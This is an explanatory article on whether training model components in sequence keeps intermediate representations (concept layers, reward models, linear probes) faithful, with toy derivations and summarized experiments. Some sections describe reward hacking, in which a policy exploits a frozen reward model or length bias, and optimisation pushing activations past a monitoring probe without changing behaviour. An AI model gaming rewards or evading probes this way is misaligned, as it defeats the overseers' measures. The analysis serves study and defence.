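# Does training components in sequence keep intermediate representations honest?

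## What are staged and joint training, and what makes a representation honest?

Staged and joint training are two ways to build an AI system in which one part produces an intermediate result and a second part uses it. In staged training, developers train the first part, hold it fixed, and then train the second. In joint training, they train both at once, so errors in the final answer also change the first part. The choice matters when people want to read the intermediate result, because training can change what a number in it means without changing the number's label.

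Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built a system of this kind to grade osteoarthritis of the knee. The first part takes an x-ray and outputs values for ten clinical findings, including bone spurs, calcification and narrowing of the joint space. The second part takes only those ten values and outputs a severity grade on a four-level scale. The data came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a collection of 36,369 data points in which radiologists had assessed both the findings and the grade. A model that predicts human-named concepts and then predicts the answer from those concepts alone is called a concept bottleneck model.

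A radiologist who sees a high value for "bone spur" beside a severe grade for a knee x-ray will assume that the value reflects how much spur is in the image, and not also the patient's age or the make of the scanner. If she decides that the "spur" is an image artefact and sets the value to zero, she expects the grade to change to what it would be for a knee without a spur. She also expects the label to stay accurate after someone retrains part of the system. In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) state the underlying condition that concepts with the same name should have the same meaning for the machine and the person.

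### Activations, gradients and freezing

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic steps. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers in those steps, and its activations are the intermediate results for a given input. In the knee model, the ten findings are the activations of one layer. Training starts from a loss, a number that is large when the output is wrong. The gradient of the loss gives how fast the loss would rise or fall if each parameter were increased slightly. An optimiser repeatedly nudges each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss.

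Gradients are computed backwards through the chain. A first-part parameter's effect on the grade is its effect on the findings multiplied by the findings' effect on the grade. An error in the grade can therefore change how the network measures bone spurs. Freezing a component means holding its parameters fixed while others train, so freezing the first part prevents this change. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes staged training as removing gradient paths from the task loss into the concepts, and calls the result a "zero-leakage protocol". Leakage is information in a concept's predicted value, beyond the concept itself, that later parts use. Some of it can be present before the freeze, so "zero-leakage" is an overstatement.

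### Four training schemes

The upstream component, g, produces the intermediate result, and the downstream component, f, uses it. The input is x, the true concept values are c, and the true answer is y. The concept loss, L_C, measures how far the predicted concepts are from c, and the task loss, L_Y, measures how far the final answer is from y. Sums are over the training examples.

| Scheme | Objective for g | Objective for f |
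|---|---|---|
| Independent | minimise Σ L_C(g(x), c) | minimise Σ L_Y(f(c), y) |
| Staged | minimise Σ L_C(g(x), c), then freeze g | minimise Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y) |
| Joint | minimise Σ [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c)] | the same sum, at the same time |
| Alternating | in each round, minimise Σ L_C(g(x), c) on the current data, with f frozen | then minimise Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y), with g frozen |

In independent training, f learns from perfect findings, but in use it receives g's imperfect ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) counts this mismatch as the scheme's main weakness. Staged training, which Koh and colleagues call "sequential", removes the mismatch because f learns from the values g produces. If g is poor at detecting calcification, f can learn to give that value less weight.

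Joint training lets the concepts shift to improve the answer. The number λ sets how much the concept labels count. As λ shrinks towards zero, the system becomes an ordinary network that ignores the labels. Koh and colleagues note that joint training approaches staged training as λ grows without limit. Joint training often gives the best accuracy on the final task, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, but its concepts can drift from their intended meanings.

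Alternating training would add nothing to the knee model. The objective for g doesn't include f, so g would end up the same as in staged training, however often the two alternated. Alternation matters only when f's behaviour changes the data g learns from, as it does with reward models.

### Concept layers, reward models and probes

The concept layer is the clearest case. Its output may feed a label predictor, such as the small network that grades knees, or a set of rules. A rule learner searches for rules such as "if the joint space is narrow and there are bone spurs, then the grade is severe". *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) lists decision trees, which are branching rules, among the designs researchers have tried as remedies for leakage.

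A reward model scores responses based on human judgement. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt x and mark the better one, y₁, and the worse one, y₂, and the reward model R learns to score y₁ higher. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, under which people prefer y₁ with probability σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)). The logistic function σ converts the difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1, so a lead of 2 points gives about 0.88. Only the difference affects this probability, so a single score has no meaning on its own.

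Developers then freeze the reward model and train the policy, the language model whose responses it scores. The danger is reward hacking: the policy gains a high reward without the quality that the reward was meant to measure. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective", and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy which maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. The standard brake is the KL penalty. The policy π maximises the average of

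R(x, y) − β · KL(π, π_ref)

where π_ref is a frozen reference model, usually the policy's own starting version, and β sets the strength of the brake. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it is the average, over responses that the policy itself generates, of log π(y) − log π_ref(y), and it equals zero when the two models agree exactly. If the policy gives a word a probability of 0.5 where the reference model gave it 0.05, that word contributes about 2.3. Most implementations use this penalty as of 2026, according to Lambert.

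This pipeline is staged training. *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) adds that developers often repeat the two phases in turn, with a new reference model for each round, which makes the scheme alternating. Joint training in its simplest form fails here. If training to maximize reward could also update the reward model, the easiest way to get a high reward would be to raise every score by the same amount. The comparison data would not prevent this, because it constrains only the differences between scores.

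A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a network's internal activations. The common linear form multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained such probes to detect wrong medical answers. They gave four language models exam questions, each with a right or wrong answer attached, asked whether the answer was correct, and recorded the activations at the end of the question. They trained only the probes, leaving the language models unchanged. Researchers usually score a probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking.

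Problems can arise when developers fine-tune the network (train it further) after fitting the probe. They may want to monitor the new network with the old probe, or they may include the probe's score in the fine-tuning objective. In both cases the network counts as the downstream component, even though the probe takes its input from inside the network.

A concept layer feeds the downstream component, so the system computes f(g(x)). A reward model or a probe judges the downstream component, so the order is closer to g(f(x)). Freezing g therefore protects different things in each case. With a frozen concept layer, the same x-ray always yields the same ten values, however f changes. With a frozen reward model, the same response always gets the same score, but training f changes which responses turn up, and some may be unlike any that the annotators compared. A frozen probe protects least, because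 after fine-tuning the same sentence can produce different activations and so get a different reading.

### Four tests of honesty

An honest representation carries the meaning that people assign to it, and no other information that later parts use. The word implies no intention in the model. Four tests make the definition concrete:

1. Accuracy: the reading matches the true value.
2. Exclusivity: the reading carries nothing else that later parts use.
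3. Correction: when someone replaces a wrong reading with the true value, the output responds as it should.
4. Durability: the reading stays valid after further training.

Accuracy is the easiest to measure. For concepts, researchers compare predictions with labels on held-out examples. For a reward model, they count how often it ranks a new pair as the annotators did, and for a probe, they report AUROC. Probes need an extra control because a flexible classifier can do well by picking up noise. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend training a second probe on random labels and comparing the two probes' performance. Accuracy also depends on the dataset. When Mishra and colleagues tested a probe, without retraining it, on two other sets of medical exam questions, its AUROC fell by 0.12 on one and 0.21 on the other.

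Exclusivity requires a component to encode only its concept. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that ordinary concept training requires a component to encode all of its concept, but not only that. A component could encode the entire input and still satisfy the objective. For example, spur values of 0.62 and 0.68 might both mean "probably a spur", while the difference between them tracks the patient's age, which f could learn to use. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, formally defines a concept as leaking task information when its predicted value has more mutual information with the answer than the true concept has. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A reward score that rises with the length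 of a response has the same problem, because the policy can then increase its reward by writing more.

The correction test relies on interventions, in which someone overwrites a predicted concept with its true value and watches the final answer. A concept layer has a slot for each concept, which makes this simple. A probe has no such slot. One substitute, which Barez and colleagues describe under the name amnesic probing, removes from the activations h whatever lies along the probe's direction w:

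h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

If removing information from a network makes its behaviour much worse, the network probably used that information. If nothing changes, the result is inconclusive, since the network may hold a second copy elsewhere. For a reward model, the nearest equivalent is to replace a wrong score with a fresh human judgement and see whether the policy learns the right behaviour from it.

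Durability means running the other three tests again once training has moved on.

### Why passing one test does not imply passing the others

A component can be accurate without being exclusive. Both spur values round to "yes", so an accuracy score counts them as correct and misses the extra information they carry. A component that outputs "no spur" for every knee is exclusive, because its output carries nothing extra, but it is useless because it never detects a spur.

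Accuracy also doesn't guarantee that a model's answer will change correctly when a concept is corrected. A probe can recover a property that the network encodes but never uses, in which case correcting it may have no effect on the answer. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm (2020)*, probes recovered a property well above chance even when it appeared in the data as random noise, irrelevant to the network's task. Concept layers help because the model computes its answer from the concepts, but Koh and colleagues concluded from their x-ray experiments that task and concept accuracy are not enough to determine how well interventions will work.

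Correcting an intermediate finding can make the final answer worse, even in a simple, leak-free system. Suppose a toy grader counts two yes-or-no findings, a bone spur and a narrow joint space. A knee has a spur and a normal joint space, so its true grade is 1. The upstream component misses the spur and wrongly reports a narrow joint space, and the two errors cancel to give the correct grade. If a radiologist fixes only the spur, the grade rises to 2, which is wrong. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, call this intervention harm and define it as the average task loss after a correction minus the average loss before it. They proved that in models with a side channel next to the concepts, the harm can be arbitrarily large even when each concept's information is in its own slot and the side channel holds nearly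 everything else the task needs. Partial corrections deserve the most attention because nobody will check hundreds of concepts by hand.

Exclusivity and correction tend to go together. Parisini and Chakraborti (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, found that their leakage scores strongly predict how a model behaves under interventions. But Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a leaky model can respond well to corrections if its training penalizes errors that remain after all the concepts have been corrected. He also argues that some leakage is often worth having, because real concept lists are incomplete and a model restricted to them loses accuracy. On that view, exclusivity matters much less than the correction test. The argument is persuasive for a user who mainly wants to fix mistakes, but weaker for one who wants to know why the model gave this grade, because a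 leaky model bases the grade partly on information that the named findings do not show.

Durability differs from the other tests, which describe a system at one moment. A reward model can rank the starting policy's responses just as people would and still give high scores to nonsense that the policy produces later. A probe can pass every check and then become inaccurate after the network is fine-tuned, even though the probe's own weights haven't changed.

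## How can later training change what an earlier component means?

Later training can undermine the meaning of an earlier component's output in four ways. Freezing the upstream component, g, reliably prevents only one of them.

| What goes wrong | What training changes | Does freezing g prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the final answer reshape g | g's own parameters | Yes |
| The downstream component, f, learns to use unintended information in g's output | f's parameters | No |
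| g receives inputs on which it was never accurate | The inputs to g | No |
| g and f share parameters | Parameters that both components use | Only if f trains no parameters that g also uses |

### Errors in the final answer reshape the concepts

Under joint training, the gradient of the task loss passes through f into g. Koh and colleagues describe this as a benefit because it lets the model refine its version of the concepts to predict the answer better. But a refined concept can stop matching its label, as a small made-up example shows.

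Let the concept c be 0 for no bone spur and 1 for a bone spur. Let a side fact s, such as the patient's age group, be −1 or +1 with equal odds, whatever c is. The correct answer is y = c + 0.5s. The input reveals both c and s, so g can output any mixture of them. Call its output for the concept z. The simplest possible f copies z and gives it as the answer. With squared errors, joint training then minimises

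(z − y)² + λ(z − c)²

and the minimum lies at

z = (y + λc) / (1 + λ) = c + 0.5s / (1 + λ)

| λ | Output z | z when c = 0 | z when c = 1 | Squared error in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | c + 0.45s | −0.45 or 0.45 | 0.55 or 1.45 | 0.002 |
| 1 | c + 0.25s | −0.25 or 0.25 | 0.75 or 1.25 | 0.063 |
| 99 | c + 0.005s | −0.005 or 0.005 | 0.995 or 1.005 | 0.245 |
| Staged training | c | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

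Rounding z to the nearest whole number recovers c in every row, so concept accuracy is 100%. But at λ = 1, the value for "bone spur" contains half of the side fact's effect on the answer.

The distortion appears at any finite λ because the two losses have different slopes at a perfect concept, z = c. If training starts there, the concept loss is at its minimum, so its slope is zero and a tiny change in z barely increases it. The task loss has a slope of 2(z − y) = −s, so the next update raises z when s is +1 and lowers it when s is −1. A larger λ pulls z back sooner, but it doesn't stop z from leaving c.

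When f copies z, a large λ makes the distortion harmless, since a deviation of 0.005 barely affects the answer. A large λ no longer prevents harm if f can be nonlinear. Suppose g outputs c + 0.01s, which gives four possible values: −0.01, 0.01, 0.99 and 1.01. Then f can round z to the nearest whole number r and answer r + 50(z − r). The four answers are −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, which are all correct, so the task loss is zero, while the concept loss is only 0.0001.

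At λ = 99, this scheme has a total loss of about 0.01, compared with 0.25 for an undistorted concept. The undistorted concept has the lower loss only when λ exceeds 2,500, but by then a deviation of 0.001 would work just as well for f, and its loss would stay lower until λ reaches 250,000. In principle, then, no finite λ removes the side fact from z, because raising λ only shrinks the deviation that encodes it.

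The example ignores some limits of real training. To read a deviation of 0.01, f has to multiply small differences by 50, and an optimiser may never find such a steep function. Noise also destroys information stored in such small deviations. Almudévar and colleagues use this in their proposed remedy, which pulls the value for a yes-or-no concept towards −3 or +3 and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. That noise would swamp a deviation of 0.01.

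Experiments support both points from the example. When Parisini and colleagues raised λ, leakage fell but levelled off above zero. Above a λ of roughly 10, the model sometimes learnt the task poorly, and either its answers got worse or leakage rose again. They also compared two models that differed only in λ (0.1 and 0.01) on 3dshapes, a set of synthetic images. Both models scored 100% on concepts and answers. When the researchers replaced every predicted concept with its true value, the model with λ = 0.1 still answered as well as a predictor trained on the true concepts, while the model with λ = 0.01 fell 67 percentage points short of that predictor.

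The toy model suggests why a correct concept value can do such damage. Correcting the spur value to exactly 1 gives f a number between 0.99 and 1.01 that it never received in training, and removes the side fact that f's answers depended on.

High concept accuracy therefore can't rule out this kind of damage. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) similarly reports, from tests on three image datasets, that leakage harms the use of concepts far more than their detection. Low accuracy is still a useful warning. In the jointly trained models of *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), poorly detected concepts leaked significantly more about the task than the others.

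Suspiciously accurate final answers are another sign of leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the amount by which a model's task accuracy exceeds the best accuracy achievable from the true concepts. In the toy example, no prediction based only on c can have an average squared error below 0.25, so a lower error proves that z carries other information. The test requires a good estimate of this limit, and it doesn't apply to models with a side channel, which may legitimately exceed the limit.

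### When the task and the concepts do not conflict

If the answer in the example were y = c, then z = c would bring both losses to zero. Both slopes would also be zero there, so joint training would not change a z that already matched c. More generally, the task loss does not push z away from the true concepts when those concepts already contain all the information the task needs.

Espinosa Zarlenga writes the condition as

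I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0

This is the mutual information between the answer Y and the input X given the true concepts C. It measures how much someone who already knew the correct concepts could still learn about the answer from the input. In the toy example with y = c + 0.5s, it equals one bit, because the input still determines whether s is −1 or +1.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real concept lists rarely meet the condition. Labelling many concepts for every example is expensive, and nobody knows in advance which ones a future task will need. For example, a list of animal features without "scales" makes reptiles hard to identify. Generating concepts automatically doesn't solve the problem, since models built on those concepts still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks.

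Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers. Training can then put information about spread into the value for tumour grade. If a clinician corrects the grade, the recommendation will then change for reasons unrelated to grade.

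Concepts can carry a lot of extra information. In one test by Almudévar and colleagues, models had to name an object's shape from concepts that described other properties of the scene. Every model predicted the concepts with 100% accuracy. An ordinary concept bottleneck model named the shape correctly 99.9% of the time, compared with 24.9% for one with a strict limit on extra information. Nearly all of the ordinary model's success came from information that its concepts were not supposed to contain.

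A complete list of concepts is not enough, because f must also be able to compute the answer from them. Suppose y = 2c and f can still only copy. The concept determines the answer, yet at λ = 1 the joint optimum is z = 1.5c, because g has to do the arithmetic that f cannot. More realistically, f might be linear and the answer might depend on whether exactly one of two findings is present, which no weighted sum of the findings can express. When Parisini and colleagues tested linear predictors, leakage was higher on nonlinear tasks than on linear ones in seven of nine comparisons.

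A concept can be impure even without a conflict. The absence of conflict removes a reason to add information, but ordinary concept training doesn't penalize information that is already there. Almudévar and colleagues found that concept layers kept some information about an object's vertical position even when the task was to name its shape, for which position was irrelevant. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) jointly trained a model on a complete set of three independent concepts. Each concept's value still predicted the other two with an AUROC above 0.6, where a pure value would have scored about 0.5.

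### A frozen component's output contains more than its concept

Staged training keeps the task from pushing side information into g, but some may still get in. Mahinpei and colleagues explain that a concept's predicted probability depends on how far the input lies from the boundary g has learned between "yes" and "no". Anything that affects this distance, such as the contrast of an x-ray, also affects the probability.

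In the bone spur example, suppose developers train g on c alone. Spurs happen to be easier to see in older patients, so g outputs 0.97 for a spur when s is +1 and 0.95 when s is −1. The developers then freeze g and train f on these values. The gap of 0.02 helps predict the answer, so f learns to use it. The output of g for any x-ray is the same as before, but the system now uses 0.97 as a sign of a spur in an older patient.

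Mahinpei and colleagues tested an extreme case with handwritten digits. They froze a network that output two probabilities, that a digit was a four and that it was a five, then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two values. The second network did better than chance, although the data contained no fours or fives.

Freezing does limit how f can use such accidents. Joint training could widen the gap between 0.97 and 0.95 until f could use it easily, whereas in staged training f can only use the gap as it is. Independent training goes further by training f on true values of exactly 0 and 1, so f can't learn what the gap means.

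### Training moves the inputs to where the component is inaccurate

Training the downstream component also changes the inputs to reward models and probes, though not to concept layers. The policy can then produce responses on which a frozen reward model no longer matches human judgement.

Goodhart's law is the general form of this problem. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (quoted in Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*). Researchers often interpret reward hacking as a case of the law, according to *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026).

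Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish several mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. "Extremal" Goodhart is the one that matches moving inputs. In it, selecting for a high score leads to cases where the old relationship between score and goal fails. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds faster than it was designed for. The same gauge predicts storm damage well in ordinary weather but badly in a hurricane.

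Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, studied a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence many human drivers. The researchers wanted to shorten commutes, but they trained the cars to maximise average speed, which goes with shorter commutes under normal driving. The trained cars blocked the ramps onto the highway. Average speed rose because traffic already on the highway flowed freely, while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. Total commute time was about 25 times as long as under the ordinary driving policy.

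Laidlaw and colleagues also proved a bound on how much a measure can mislead. Let r be the correlation between the measure and the true goal under an ordinary "base" policy. Express both gains in standard deviations under that policy. Then, as long as the new policy does nothing that the base policy never did,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [measured gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

Here χ² (chi-squared) measures how far behaviour has moved from the base policy. For each pair of situation and action that the new policy produces, we divide its frequency under the new policy by its frequency under the base policy. χ² is the average of these ratios over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1.

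Suppose r is 0.8 and training raises the measured score by one standard deviation. If the average ratio is 2, then χ² is 1 and performance on the true goal has improved by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If the ratio is 5, then χ² is 4 and the bound drops to −0.25, so performance on the true goal may have fallen. The two cases have the same measure and the same correlation with the goal under the base policy, and differ only in how far training moved the policy. This is why penalties for moving away from a starting policy can help where freezing the measure cannot.

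A measure can also mislead on familiar inputs. Suppose a score equals true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of the same width. A response that scores 4 points above average then has an expected quality only 2 points above average, because choosing high scores favors lucky noise as well as quality. Manheim and Garrabrant call this "regressional" Goodhart and note that it affects every imperfect measure. By itself it is fairly mild, since a higher score still means higher expected quality.

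Rare but very large errors in a measure are more dangerous than normally distributed ones. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a measure that equals the goal plus an error. With normally distributed errors, Goodhart's law has only a weak effect. But if very large errors are common enough compared with very large values of the goal, they account for most of the highest scores. Among those scores, a higher score then goes with a lower value of the goal, so maximising the measure harms the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped the usual assumption that the error is independent of the goal and still found that the frequency of extreme errors matters a great deal.

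Correlation can mislead in a third way, when two traits share a cause, and this is how a reward model might come to score length. In an example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so length predicts quality until the policy starts adding words without adding information.

These failures are hard to catch early. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that weak optimisation may show no breakdown, because it stays within the range where the measure works, while stronger optimisation can suddenly leave that range.

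Fine-tuning a network on a new task may also shift its activations enough to make an old probe inaccurate, even when nobody is using the probe's score as a target. Goodhart's law doesn't describe this case well, since nothing selects for errors that improve the score. But if developers add the score to the training objective, the optimiser can push activations across the probe's boundary without changing the network's behaviour. I expect this second case to be worse, because training on the score selects for the probe's errors.

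### The components share weights

The two components may also share weights. Suppose a shared layer computes h = wx, with w equal to 1. The concept readout is h, which correctly equals x. Another output also uses h as its answer, but the correct answer is 1.2x. Training on the answer raises w to 1.2, which makes the concept readout 20% too high. Freezing the readout would not have prevented this, because the weight that changed is in the shared layer.

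Reward models show where developers have to draw the line. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, describe the common design: take a pretrained language model, remove its last layer, and add a new one that outputs a single score. In its simplest form the score is

R(x, y) = η · φ(x, y)

where φ is the list of numbers with which the language model represents a prompt x and response y, and η is a list of learned weights. If the reward model is a separate copy, developers can freeze both η and φ while they train the policy. If the policy and the reward model use the same φ, freezing η alone protects very little. Each policy update changes φ, so the same response can get a different score the next day.

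A probe is a borderline case between shared weights and moving inputs. Its own weights may be separate, but its reading also depends on every layer below it. If those layers count as part of the upstream component, the problem is shared weights; otherwise, it is moving inputs.

Developers can prevent interference by freezing the shared layers or by giving each component its own copy. Freezing leaves f with fewer parameters to train, and copying takes more memory. Neither option is available when a single language model uses the same weights to write its reasoning and then its answer, because training it to give better answers also changes the weights that produce the reasoning.

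## Do concepts stay truer when the concept layer is trained first?

In the founding comparison by Koh and colleagues, independent, staged and joint models predicted concepts about equally well. But when the researchers replaced predicted concepts with true ones, the independent models' final answers improved the most. The advantage of staged over joint training is less settled and depends heavily on how people labelled the concepts.

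### Knee x-rays and birds

The knee x-rays came from 4,172 patients, and no patient appeared in both the training and the test data. Of the ten concepts, four grade bone spurs, four grade hardening of the bone and two grade narrowing of the joint space, each at a particular place in the knee. The upstream component was a standard image network already trained on everyday photographs, and the downstream component was a small three-layer network.

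The second dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species. The task is to name the species, and the concepts are 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the wings are black. The downstream component was a single linear layer. Crowdworkers had labelled the photographs inconsistently, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow got the label "black wings".

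They also trained a standard network without the concept labels, then fitted linear probes to it to see how well the probes could recover the concepts. The x-ray errors below are root mean square errors, which measure the typical size of a mistake. The severity grade runs from 0 to 3. The bird errors are percentages of wrong answers.

| Scheme | X-ray grade error | X-ray concept error | Bird species error | Bird concept error |
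|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Staged | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard | 0.441 | 0.680 (probe) | 17.5% | 9.3% (probe) |

On the x-rays, the staged model performed as well as the joint one and slightly better than the standard network, and it matched the standard network's accuracy with only about a quarter of the training data. On the birds, the staged model was 4.4 percentage points less accurate than the joint model and 6.8 points less accurate than the standard network.

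The joint bird model also predicted the concepts slightly better than the staged one, which is surprising if joint training pulls concepts away from their labels. This may be because the majority vote gives every crow the same 112 labels. A network that recognises a crow can then predict all of them from the species alone, so learning to name species also helps it predict the concepts. Koh and colleagues also chose the λ for each dataset that gave the best final answers while keeping concept accuracy high, so these joint models were not extreme cases.

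### Correcting the concepts

Koh and colleagues then simulated a radiologist who corrects the x-ray findings one at a time in a fixed order. Correcting two of the ten findings reduced the error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model did slightly worse than the other two without corrections, but best of the three when all ten findings were corrected.

The reason is that the values f trains on can differ from those it later receives. Independent training trains f on true concept values, which are also what it receives when every concept is corrected. Staged and joint training instead train f on g's predictions. For example, if g never outputs more than 0.8 for a bone spur, f learns to treat 0.8 as a definite spur, and a corrected value of 1 lies outside the range it trained on.

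Independent and staged training produce g in the same way, so the independent model's advantage comes entirely from f, not from truer concepts. Only the comparison between staged and joint models isolates the effect of letting the task change the concepts.

That effect can be harmful when the concept labels have little weight in training. An x-ray model trained jointly with λ = 0.01 did slightly worse with the true concepts than with its own predictions. The design of f also matters. When Koh and colleagues replaced the three-layer f with a single linear layer, corrections helped less, for reasons they couldn't explain. This happened even in staged and independent models, whose concepts were the same as before.

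Correcting the bird models was more awkward. In the staged and joint versions, f received logits, which are unbounded scores that a logistic function would turn into probabilities. No particular logit corresponds to a true "yes", so the researchers used the 95th percentile of the training logits for "yes" and the 5th for "no". They corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours. The independent model again responded best to the corrections, which did not help the joint model.

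Part of this failure came from the crude way of entering corrections. Koh and colleagues trained another joint model that passed probabilities to f, so they could enter a correction directly as 0 or 1. This model responded well to corrections. Without them, its error was 22.4%, compared with 19.9% for the earlier joint model and 24.3% for the staged model. Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, also passed probabilities to f in their joint models. They tested ways of choosing which concept to ask a person about, on birds, knee x-rays and chest x-rays, and found qualitatively similar results for independent and joint models.

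### Changed backgrounds

A bird classifier can learn to recognise the background instead of the bird. To test for this, Koh and colleagues cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background. They gave each species its own type of background in the training images, so all the robins might appear against the sky. They then shuffled the pairings for the test images, so the robins might appear on grassy plains.

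The standard network misidentified 62.7% of the test species, compared with 48.2% for both the independent and joint models and 49.6% for the staged model. The concept layer therefore helped a good deal, but the order of training made almost no difference. Because many species share each attribute, black wings appear against many backgrounds in training, which makes the background a poor predictor of wing colour. The joint model could in principle have passed background information through its concepts, but its error rate is no evidence that it did.

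### What corrections do on other data

Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* and again found that independent models generally respond best to corrections. But on SkinCon, a set of skin images, correcting concepts increased the average error of both the staged and the joint models, whichever method the researchers used to choose which concepts to correct.

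They suspect that the concept list was too short for the task, which freezing g can't fix. With every concept corrected, the error fell to zero on the bird data but stayed at about 29% on SkinCon. A synthetic test supports this explanation. When Shin and colleagues hid half of the concepts that determined the answer, full correction left an error of about 13%, compared with zero when they hid none.

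Shin and colleagues also found a flaw in the usual way of correcting bird concepts. Researchers commonly enter zero for an attribute that isn't visible in the photograph, as Koh and colleagues did, but a bird whose wings are out of view may still have black wings. On photographs for which the model had already predicted every concept correctly, corrections should have changed nothing, but they raised the error to more than seven times its original level. Some of the apparent harm from corrections in bird experiments may therefore come from entering wrong values.

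A related problem is that the majority vote mislabels atypical birds. Most black terns in the dataset have black underparts, but a few have white ones. After the vote, all of them are labeled as having black underparts. For some of the white-bellied birds, Shin and colleagues found that the model named the species correctly only if it wrongly predicted black underparts. A concept layer that passes the accuracy test on such labels describes the typical member of a species, not necessarily the bird in the photograph.

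### Labels for each photograph

An informal experiment, published as a blog post, used the bird data without the majority vote. Each photograph kept its own messy labels for 109 attributes, so the species no longer determined the concepts. This made the task harder and the differences between the schemes much larger. The accuracies below are approximate.

| Scheme | Species accuracy, no corrections | Species accuracy, all concepts corrected |
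|---|---|---|
| Independent | near 0% | 40–50% |
| Staged | 40% | 30% |
| Joint | 70% | 15% |

Correcting every concept lowered the staged model's score by about 10 percentage points and the joint model's by about 55. Before correction, the joint model led by 30 points, far more than the 4.4 points in the original comparison. Much of that lead seems to have come from information in the concept layer beyond the labelled attributes, since the joint model fell below the staged one once true labels replaced its predictions.

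Joint training changed attributes most when they were almost always absent or almost always present. These attributes carry little information of their own, so they have more room to encode other information.

Another result bears on the opposite approach, freezing f while g trains. In this test, the f from a staged model received concept values from jointly trained models, which it had never received in training. It identified species more accurately with these values than with those from its own g. Joint training had evidently changed when the concepts switched on in ways that an ordinary f could already use. Freezing f while training g on the answer would therefore not keep the concepts true.

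This is the clearest evidence that staged training keeps concepts truer than joint training, but it comes from one dataset and an informal write-up. All models trained for the same fixed period, and the staged model learned more slowly, so its accuracy may have been understated. Its concepts were better than the joint model's but not fully reliable, since it also got worse when corrected.

### Training the concepts first, then both parts

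Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, tried to combine the advantages of the two schemes. In their hybrid schedule, g trains alone on the concept labels for the first half of training. Then both parts train together on the joint objective, with smaller steps. The hope is that g will learn good concepts first and that the joint training will then improve the answers without changing the concepts much.

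They tested the schedule on the birds, the knee x-rays and a set of handwritten digits. Besides accuracy, they measured how easily an attacker could corrupt the concepts. The attacker tries to remove a concept without changing the final answer, using pixel changes too small for a person to notice. For the x-rays, whose concepts are grades, an attack succeeded if it moved a predicted grade by more than a set amount.

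| Scheme | Bird species error | Bird concept error | Bird attacks that succeeded | X-ray grade error | X-ray concept error | X-ray attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged | 24% | 7% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.56 | 54% |
| Hybrid | 21% | 11% | 59% | 0.40 | 0.58 | 54% |
| Joint | 19% | 13% | 66% | 0.38 | 0.58 | 62% |

On the bird data, the hybrid model reversed about three-fifths of the drop in answer accuracy caused by staging, but it lost two-thirds of staging's advantage in concept accuracy. Starting with accurate concepts evidently doesn't keep them as accurate once errors in the answer can change g again.

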